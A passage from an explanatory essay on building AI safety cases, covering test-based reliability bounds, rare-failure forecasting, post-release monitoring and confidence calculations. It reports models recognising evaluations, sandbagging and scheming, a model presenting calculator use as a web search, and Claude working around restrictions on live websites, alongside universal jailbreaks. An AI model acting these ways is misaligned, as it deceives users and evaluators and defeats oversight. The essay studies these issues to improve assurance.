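After 300,000 clean requests, such a person should give even odds that the next 300,000 will also be clean, but only a 1 in 11 chance that the next three million will be.

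They also found that debugging brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In tests of a command-and-control system, reaching an average of 289 units of running time between failures took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 units took 70 times that long. Any repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in a repaired system has to be partly rebuilt.

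A company's record of safe releases doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a developer has released nine models without serious harm. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of another success after *n* successes in *n* trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which gives the tenth model about a 91% chance of being safe too. This figure assumes that every release is equally risky, which is optimistic when each model is more capable than the last.

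### Starting from what an expert believes

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test results show. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible miss rate, and updates it as evidence comes in. Hardly anyone can honestly supply a full prior, so in conservative Bayesian inference the expert states only one or two beliefs, and the analyst assumes the worst about everything else.

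The simplest version resembles the case in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), where an expert states a claim and their confidence in it. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that the assistant's miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000. In the worst case consistent with this belief, there is a 10% chance that the stack misses everything. The expected miss rate is then about 10%, which is too high to be useful.

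Suppose the stack passes 10,000 representative tests. This rules out a stack that misses everything, so the most damaging remaining possibility is a miss rate of about 1 in 9,000, which is high enough to matter but low enough to have had a fair chance of passing. The worst-case expected miss rate falls to about 1.4 in 100,000. Someone who initially considered all miss rates equally likely would expect about 10 in 100,000 after the same tests, so the expert's belief improves the result about sevenfold.

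However, the tests may not have made the expert's original claim any more certain. If the expert is wrong, the true miss rate might be only slightly above 1 in 100,000, and 10,000 tests can't distinguish that from a rate slightly below. In this worst case, confidence in the bound stays at 90%. Results like this can be too pessimistic to be useful, and *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a doctoral thesis, proposes ways to make them less so.

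The method is only a partial answer, because somebody has to justify the 90%. That may be possible for a small piece of ordinary code, such as a read-only database login. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. For a classifier that is a few months old, an expert would have little basis for such confidence apart from the tests, which should not be counted twice.

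### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A language model can refuse the same request 999 times and give a harmful answer once, so a tester can measure how likely each request is to get a harmful answer, instead of just recording a pass or a fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used such measurements to predict failures that had not yet occurred.

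A request's elicitation probability, *p*, is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. The tester converts each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and looks at the ten highest scores in a test set. Statistical theory suggests that the highest score among *n* requests should often rise linearly with the logarithm of *n*. The tester fits this line to the test results and extends it to the number of requests expected in public use.

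In their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues tried to get Claude models to explain how to make dangerous substances. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

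In a safety case, a forecast like this is closer to an order-of-magnitude estimate than a point estimate. Most of the forecasts also estimated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. The method assumes that public requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt.

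Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to measure the probabilities themselves. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, which gives harmful answers much more often. They sample *k* answers from the unsafe version and correct for the difference:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

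Here *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and *q* is the probability that the unsafe version does. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer has a weight of 1/1,000. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000.

Their results also show that tests that send each request once can miss harmful answers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 requests, none of which contained a jailbreak. When they took only the model's most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

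Small changes in wording mattered even more. Rephrasing one request raised another model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%, so a precise estimate for one wording may be almost irrelevant to another. Angell and colleagues were able to predict the worst risk among requests they had held back, but this was easier than predicting what strangers will ask, because the held-back requests were rewordings from the same collection, which they apparently split at random.

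Later work has found limits to this approach. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for producing realistic examples of rare behaviour, including the kind of altered model that Angell and colleagues use. It checked them against real rare responses, found by generating 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts. No method was accurate while using little compute. The methods that used little compute stopped improving after about 100,000 uses of the model. Training on real examples eventually did better, but only after about a million uses, because it required finding those examples first.

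Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied still lower probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that the best method depends on which errors matter most. Some methods often return an estimate of exactly zero because they never find an input that triggers the behaviour. Another tends to overestimate, which is the better error for a safety case that needs an upper bound on risk. But they worked with very small models and predicted single words, so it is too early to use their estimates for an assistant with several safeguards.

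### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested a different kind of forecast on models it later released. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write it instead. An AI grader then counts how often the new model misbehaves. After release, they run the same grader on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

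They applied this to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. The results fit the distinction between direction and amount unusually well. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts. Its predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

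For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

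Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Better engineering could reduce some of them, so later forecasts may well be more accurate. Rates also varied over a single model's lifetime, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. A forecast of one fixed rate would therefore be wrong for part of the year even if it were right on average.

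The method can also help outside reviewers. Using a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues were right about 64% of the time when predicting which of two models would misbehave more. This is better than chance but only weakly supports a comparative claim.

All these forecasts are about how a model behaves in ordinary conversations. They don't cover attackers who change their requests after encountering a new safeguard. Also, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

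### How public use departs from the test

Littlewood and Strigini point out that software's reliability can only be defined for a particular environment. Mechanical engineers can often test a part under more stress than it will face in use. Nobody has a comparable scale for software, so a developer can't show that its test was "harder" than public use and conclude that public use is safe. The guard model that stopped nearly everything from one automated attacker and much less from another illustrates how misleading a single scale of difficulty would be.

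#### New tasks and tools

People find uses that a developer did not plan for, and companies connect assistants to new tools after release. A test set based on earlier conversations contains no requests that use those tools. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for frontier models, whose capabilities depend on the prompt, the setting and the tools available.

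Tools are also hard to include in a test. A coding agent may make hundreds of changes to files and services, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a second model that compared real and simulated runs picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. When they gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, which is about chance. This is encouraging for familiar tools, but the method can't be used for tools that don't exist yet.

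In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The report doesn't give a rate that anyone could apply to public use, but it is good evidence that a careful developer had failed to anticipate a kind of behaviour, and that harm can happen during testing itself.

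#### Changed versions

A system can also change without its developer noticing. Part of Yang's study of AI judges ran on an older model than the one Yang had requested, and the same could happen in deployment if a provider switches to a backup model during an outage. The instructions to the model, the classifier thresholds and the model itself may also change on different days. A safety case should therefore list the exact configuration it covers and the changes that require a new test.

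#### Models that notice the test

Many current models can recognise a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of records from every kind of traditional test, but only about 5% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In replayed conversations, three measures of test awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

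A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. But in December 2026 AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and to 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the developer will measure a miss rate of about 1.4%. If it suspects one in only 5% of real conversations, the miss rate in public use will be about 9.6%, seven times as high. More tests of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty around the 1.4% estimate but wouldn't bring it closer to 9.6%.

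The two rates in this example are invented, and a model may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. The developer can check by comparing runs with and without signs of suspicion. But if 960 of 1,000 runs show these signs, only 40 don't, and those may differ from the rest in other ways. Replaying real conversations is probably better, because it removes most of the clues that the model is being tested.

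### Forecasting one month ahead

A developer that can't predict risk over the whole life of a product may still be able to predict it for the next few weeks and correct problems as they appear. Clymer and colleagues build their example safety case around this idea. Their imaginary developer follows three policies:

1. Test dangerous capabilities and safeguards before release, and release the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
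2. Keep testing after release. Red-teamers continue to look for weaknesses for months, search the internet for new jailbreaks, and may buy them on black markets as a real attacker might.
3. If a test predicts that risk will cross the threshold, correct the problem within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

As long as the developer keeps testing, the safety case needs an upper bound on risk only for the next month. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary. To check whether it is short enough, they use the uplift model to simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets any request past the safeguards. Simulated attackers begin their attempts at random times, and at some point the safeguards stop working altogether.

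Risk rises gradually over several months, because attackers need time to make use of the answers, and then levels off. With the settings in the example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month correction period is short enough.

The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the one month begins when the developer identifies the problem, so the developer has two months to discover the jailbreak. If discovery takes ten weeks, a correction that uses the full month will come too late.

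The simulation assumes that the assistant behaves like the unprotected version when its safeguards aren't working, that an attacker's progress depends only on how far they have already got and which assistant they are using, and that the jailbreak changes neither the number nor the timing of attempts. The last assumption is doubtful, since a widely shared jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise never have tried. A surge of new attempts would make the crossing point come earlier.

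Correction also limits the harm from a wrong forecast. In the earlier worked example, safeguards that doubled attackers' time kept uplift at 0.135 extra successes a year, compared with 0.405 for the unprotected assistant. If the safeguards failed for four months, they would allow at most about 0.09 additional successes. A failure that went unnoticed for a year would allow up to 0.27. To make this calculation, the developer needs to know how long a failure could last, but not when it will happen.

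Clymer and colleagues' only evidence that the developer will correct a problem within a month is the policy that says so. This deserves more scrutiny than they give it, because restricting access could cost the company a lot of money, and the people responsible for revenue may dispute the risk estimate. A reviewer should ask who has authority to restrict access, whether anyone can overrule them, and whether the company has ever restricted access before.

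### Keeping the safety case up to date

Under these policies the evidence keeps changing, so a safety case written once before release would soon be out of date. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposed a partly automated system for revising safety cases. The system uses safety performance indicators, an idea borrowed from self-driving cars. Each indicator is a measurement attached to a particular claim, with a limit that triggers a review of that claim.

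For the imaginary assistant, some indicators might be these.

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read flagged conversations within a day | Age of the oldest unread conversation | More than 24 hours |
| The public uses the configuration that the developer tested | Version names in the logs | Any mismatch |
| Few harmful requests are in uncovered languages | Share of flagged requests in those languages | More than 2% |
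| Finding a universal jailbreak takes months | Red team's time to find one | Less than six weeks |

A trigger means that part of the argument has lost support, though the system hasn't necessarily become dangerous. The developer has to repair that part or lower the claim. Because each indicator belongs to a specific claim, the developer can also see which other claims depend on that one. The assistant's review backlog, for example, would have triggered the first indicator within days and cast doubt on the estimated effect of account bans.

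More recent work suggests better indicators. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among recent requests, which could rise before any request succeeds. Williams and colleagues include checking the forecast after release as a standard step in their method. A developer that did this for every model would have a record of its errors and could then widen its next forecast by the amount its past forecasts missed.

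Rare failures are still hard to monitor directly. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a harmful answer and staff read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a day, they will find a harmful answer every 100 days on average. Even if the rate tripled, they would have a 41% chance of finding none in the following month. To notice the change within a month, the developer has to use classifiers and red teams to search where harmful answers are likely, so it depends partly on the same safeguards whose failure it wants to detect.

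### When correction comes too late

Monitoring and correction can keep risk low only if the developer can notice and fix a problem before serious harm occurs. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. If a jailbreak let someone do large-scale damage within days, a one-month correction period would be too long.

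Some harms also can't be reversed. A developer can close an account, but it can't take back instructions that a user has copied. If it publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run the model, it can't withdraw them from people who have downloaded them. For such harms, the developer needs an adequate bound on the rate of harm before release. Representative testing can't establish a bound below about 3/n, so for lower rates the developer needs another argument, such as good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

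An undetected failure is a problem even when the harm is slow. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak may keep it secret, in which case the one-month correction period never begins. Clymer and colleagues try to reduce this risk by paying people who report jailbreaks and by buying jailbreaks on black markets, but neither will work on an attacker who doesn't want to sell. A month with no detected failures might mean that the safeguards are working or that attackers have found a way past both the safeguards and the monitoring.

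A developer can measure part of this delay with a drill. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response to a new weakness before release. For example, a small team could plant a working jailbreak in an isolated copy of the service, without telling the staff who monitor it, and record how long those staff take to discover and fix it. If they take seven weeks, the developer should use seven weeks in its risk model. If they never find it, the developer has no basis for claiming that it would correct a real one within a month.

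## Stating confidence in the whole argument

If a drill shows that staff need seven weeks to find a planted jailbreak, one step in the developer's safety case has failed. A full case has dozens of steps about test results, reviewers, attackers and the company's own promises, and few are certain. The people who decide on release need to know how much to trust the conclusion.

### Two different probabilities

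A developer who claims that an assistant lets through at most 3% of harmful requests might be 90% sure of the argument for that claim, since the test requests could have been too easy or the grader could have missed some harmful answers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this confidence to that of a weather forecaster who is 95% sure of sun because past forecasts of sun have been right 19 times out of 20. An AI developer has released too few models to calculate confidence this way and has to rely mostly on judgement.

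Bloomfield (2024) gives a formula that combines the two probabilities:

expected risk = c × (claimed risk) + (1 − c) × (risk if the argument is wrong)

Here *c* is the confidence in the argument. Suppose a developer claims that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million, is 99% sure of its argument, and thinks the chance could be as high as one in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. The expected risk is then about one in 100,000, a hundred times the claimed figure. Lowering the claimed chance to one in a billion would hardly change the expected risk, but raising confidence to 99.9% would cut it by about 90%.

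The same evidence usually supports a stronger claim with less confidence. The imaginary assistant let through 20 of 1,000 test requests. Someone who started with no opinion about the miss rate should now be about 44% sure that it is at most 2%, 82% sure that it is at most 2.5%, and 97% sure that it is at most 3%. These figures account only for sampling error on requests like those in the test, so confidence in the same claims about public use would be lower.

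Barrett and colleagues describe this trade-off for cyber misuse. A developer could claim that its model poses no cyber risk, but it would have little confidence in the argument. It could have more confidence in a weaker claim, such as that the chance of losses above a given dollar amount is no more than a given percentage.

### How Assurance 2.0 works

Barrett and colleagues tested Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence, so their method has four parts: checking the logic, searching for defeaters, assessing the doubts that remain, and only then calculating a probability. They explain the method further in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024).

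An argument is logically sound if its evidence is good enough and each claim follows from the ones below it. Often a claim follows only if an extra condition, called a side-claim, also holds. For example, if the stack stopped 98% of test requests, the developer can apply that result to public use only with a side-claim such as "requests from the public are no harder to stop than those in the test". Once the developer has written the side-claim down, a reviewer can challenge it.

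Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a piece of evidence measures from what the developer uses it to show. In the Second World War, American bombers came back with more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines, because the planes with badly damaged engines hadn't come back. It would have been a mistake to treat those holes as a reason to armour the fuselage. An AI developer could make the same mistake with its logs of flagged conversations, which contain only the misuse that a classifier detected.

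A reviewer can weigh evidence by asking how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a safe model passes an alignment test 99% of the time, and an unsafe model passes it 90% of the time because it detects that it is being tested. Someone who was 50% sure that a model was safe should be only 52% sure after it passes. More tests of the same kind may add little, because a model that detected one would probably detect the rest.

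The search for defeaters covers doubts about a claim, its evidence, and the inference from the evidence to the claim. An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that claim, up to the top of the argument. The developer can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or accept the doubt as residual.

Some engineers count how many defeaters, or doubts about the argument, the developer has resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a notation in which 8|10 means that eight of ten defeaters have been resolved. The notation does not determine how much confidence this should give. If a reviewer finds two more defeaters, 8|10 becomes 8|12, which looks worse, although the case may now be better understood than one that nobody has examined.

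The developer has to show that the risk from a residual doubt is small. Barrett and colleagues had trouble doing this for the cyber safety case they studied, which relied on monitoring to catch new kinds of AI-enabled attack. They doubted that monitoring would catch every such attack quickly. To accept that doubt, a developer would have to estimate the harm from attacks that nobody has yet imagined.

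### Combining confidence across the steps

Barrett and colleagues applied the last part of the method to a small fragment of that case, using probabilities they made up for illustration. The fragment supports the claim that the company would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take its AI offline.

| Component | Confidence in the component | Confidence in its side-claim | Product |
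|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The company takes the AI offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| There is no delay between these steps | 80% | | 80% |

The fragment has seven components, counting side-claims. Assurance 2.0 originally offered two ways to combine them:

product: c = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

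sum of doubts: c ≥ 1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − cₙ)]

Multiplying the confidence levels gives 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so they give only a trivial lower bound of zero on confidence in the whole argument.

To reach 95% confidence in the fragment, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, whichever method it used. With *n* equally certain components, the required confidence in each is 0.95^(1/n) for the product and 1 − 0.05/n for the sum of doubts. For 50 components, both formulas give about 99.9%. If the developer had 99.3% confidence in each of the 50, the product would be about 70%.

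It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.9% sure of some of these components. One is a prediction that executives will shut down a profitable product within a day, and Barrett and colleagues list commercial pressure on that decision as a defeater.

Both methods assume that the claim fails if any one component fails. The product is also exact only if the doubts are unrelated, or if the developer judged each component assuming that the earlier ones hold, as Anthropic did in its four-step argument about internal use. Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) that the three main steps of the fragment have this form, because each starts where the previous one ends.

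Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a valid lower bound on confidence in the whole argument, however the doubts are related. Barrett and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that this method also assumes independence. The bound equals the true confidence only if no two components could fail together. When all the components must hold, shared doubts make the true confidence higher than the bound, for the same confidence in each component. For example, suppose each of seven components has 99.3% confidence, and the only thing that could defeat any of them is a cut to the safety team's budget, which would defeat them all. Confidence in the whole would then be 99.3%, while the bound would be about 95%.

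The two methods also penalise careful authors. Someone who replaces a single judgement of 95% with five well-explained steps at 98% each ends up with 90%. Deleting a weak branch of the argument raises the total, even if the conclusion no longer follows without it. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use and now choose the formula according to how the claims are related.

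### Several arguments for one claim

A developer can also support one claim with several arguments, each enough on its own. The claim loses its support only if all of them fail, so the doubts multiply instead of adding up. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives engineers 95% confidence in a claim about some software, and an automated inspection of the code gives them 90%. If the two arguments fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%.

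Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the resulting 99.5% by their confidence that the arguments are independent, which they put at 90%, and get 89.5%. This seems too pessimistic, because it is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Even if the arguments overlapped completely, the engineers would still have that 95%, so a better estimate is about 99%.

The larger danger is a flaw that the arguments share. Suppose the imaginary developer has two arguments that its assistant won't enable a serious cyberattack. The first is that the safeguards stop nearly all such requests, and the second is that the model lacks the skill to help much. The developer is 95% confident in each, which would give a combined confidence of 99.75% if they were independent. But both arguments depend on tests, and a model that recognised the tests might refuse more readily and hide its skill. If this possibility accounts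 for three of the five percentage points of doubt in each argument, combined confidence is only about 97%. The remaining doubt is about twelve times what it would be if the arguments were independent, and a third argument based on tests with the same weakness couldn't bring it below 3%.

Safeguards that miss the same requests also cause this problem. A reviewer can look for it by listing each argument's assumptions and checking which appear more than once.

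### A panel of language models

All these calculations need a probability for each component, and many of those probabilities can come only from expert judgement. One way to collect it is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They assigned the copies 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates came close together.

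The panel first answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that events it rated 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. It then assessed eight defeaters in the cyber safety case. It put the chance that models would scheme and get around fine-tuning at 19%, and rated the other seven defeaters between 62% and 73% likely to hold up. Over ten repeats of the whole procedure, the estimates typically varied by four to seven percentage points.

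Barrett and colleagues value this consistency because it would let a third party reproduce the result. But the panel members are copies of one model, so they share its training data and blind spots whatever roles they play, and they could agree on the same wrong answer every time. The procedure also gives more weight to members whose estimates change least between rounds, even though an estimate can stay the same without being well founded.

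Good calibration is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A forecaster who gave every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions that turn out "yes", would be perfectly calibrated but unhelpful. This panel did tend to give less extreme probabilities than Metaculus, and its seven high estimates are too close together to help much in identifying the most serious defeater.

A current model would probably forecast better, but 50 copies of it would still not be equivalent to 50 independent experts. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from AI. The wide gap between human and simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' ransomware study is a good reason to compare the two before relying on either.

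### Are the numbers worth having?

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They made small changes to the inventors' own examples and got implausible results from every method, according to Bloomfield and Rushby.

In one example, a system's safety depended on its list of hazards being complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from about 90% to 86%. Methods that take averages have another problem. Two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten parts at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%, although confidence in the weaker one is still 50%.

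Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would reject the first argument before anyone calculated a number, because nobody with 0.01% confidence in the hazard list could judge it complete. They call the averaging example contrived because, if an author split one large test into ten small ones, each would deserve less confidence than the original. The first reply deals with the extreme case but is less helpful for a subclaim that half the reviewers would accept, and AI safety cases contain many of those. For these, the result depends on a human judgement about whether the argument is sound, and that judgement may be as hard as the original question.

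Practitioners are also sceptical. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who work on safety cases. Thirteen viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone can reduce a nuanced judgement to a number.

The best reason to put a number on confidence in the whole argument is that doing so exposes weak points, even if nobody believes the number. In the seven-day fragment, Barrett and colleagues estimated that refuting the doubt about detecting attacks would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the doubt about executives following the shutdown plan would raise it only to 20%. None of these figures is a credible measure of safety, but the difference between them is a reason to investigate detection first. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise say that the absolute values have little significance and are meant for comparison.

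Comparisons can also depend on the starting figures. If the developer had invented different ones, the shutdown plan might have ranked as the more urgent problem. The developer should therefore vary the figures over a reasonable range and trust the ranking only if it stays the same.

### What AI safety cases leave out

Confidence also depends on evidence that AI developers rarely put in their safety cases. Feakins and colleagues compared research on safety cases for frontier AI with practice in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. Their main criticism is that AI safety cases mostly examine a finished model.

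In established practice, engineers identify hazards, assess and control the risk from each, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and record all this as they design the system. They build the safety case from that work and maintain it until they retire the system. For an AI model, the case might record why the developer removed certain material from the training data, or how managers weighed a new design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read. A case that covers only the model's release includes few such decisions.

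Feakins and colleagues also object to having a separate safety case for each stage, such as the first phase of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. They disagree with a suggestion in earlier research that a company's culture and training matter mainly for less capable systems. They think a safe organisation matters more as models become more capable and harder to understand.

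By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 1,000 hours of operation without failure justify only even odds of another 1,000. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, someone who was already 95% confident that the system had no critical faults could expect about another 10,000. Aircraft makers get that prior confidence largely from how they design and check their software. Better records of a large neural network's development would help, but probably much less than they do for aircraft, because developers can't yet check the network in the same way.

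### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). The safety case argues that a model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm this way, and tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro has neither.

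*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes a review in which six people spent about a day a week for three months assessing the case with Assurance 2.0. The paper praises the case as unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters, but reports serious gaps.

Some of the gaps concern what the claim means. Google DeepMind didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They were also unsure whether the company had used the case in any release decision.

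The reviewers also challenged the idea that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Both were accidents that involved no concealment, though only CrowdStrike is a full counterexample because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold. An AI with the same access could presumably do similar damage on purpose with a single change that passed ordinary checks.

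The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on these particular test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. Google DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Developers are also trying to improve some of these abilities because they make a model more useful, so the reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

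The reviewers gave no figure for confidence in the whole case. They thought such a figure was most useful once an argument is sound and its defeaters are resolved, and this case hadn't reached that point. They also tried weighing the evidence numerically, but reported the results in words because the probabilities were too subjective.

The review is good evidence that outsiders can find important problems in a published safety case, even with little help from the developer. It is weaker evidence for Assurance 2.0, since Bloomfield was one of the reviewers and a less formal review might have found many of the same gaps. The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a release decision, which may be unfair if Google DeepMind meant it only as research.

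### Reporting to the person who decides

A board member won't read the whole argument, and a short summary can mislead whether it uses words or numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, and the Challenger disaster, where managers trusted numerical estimates over engineers' concerns about how the seals would perform in the cold. A useful report therefore needs to include what the claim depends on as well as how likely it is to be true.

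For the imaginary assistant, the core of the report might fit in one table.

| Part | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next month, at most 9% of harmful requests from the public will get a harmful answer. |
| Conditions | The service runs the versions and thresholds that we tested. Real attackers succeed at most three times as often as our test requests did. |
| Range | The miss rate was between 1.2% and 3.1% on requests like those in our test. In public use it could be anywhere up to 9%, or higher if the conditions fail. |
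| Largest doubts | We have not measured how much better real attackers do. Both classifiers use the same small language model. All 19 test requests in uncovered languages got through. |
| What would withdraw the claim | Someone finds a jailbreak that works on most requests, more than 9% of a fresh set of test requests get through, or the logs show an untested version. |

The 9% limit depends on an assumption that nobody has tested, which the table lists next to the claim. A single confidence figure would not show this assumption. A developer that also gives such a figure should say who made the judgement and what evidence they had seen.

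Barrett and colleagues recommend a chart that separately shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, how far experts agree, and any numerical confidence. A director could then see, for example, that a well-built argument relies on weak evidence. They also advise stating risks in negative terms, because people accept a risk more readily when told that something goes well 90% of the time than when told that it goes badly 10% of the time.

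The developer should write the withdrawal conditions before release and name the person who will act on them. Otherwise, people under pressure to keep the service running could always find a reason to treat a new jailbreak as an exception.
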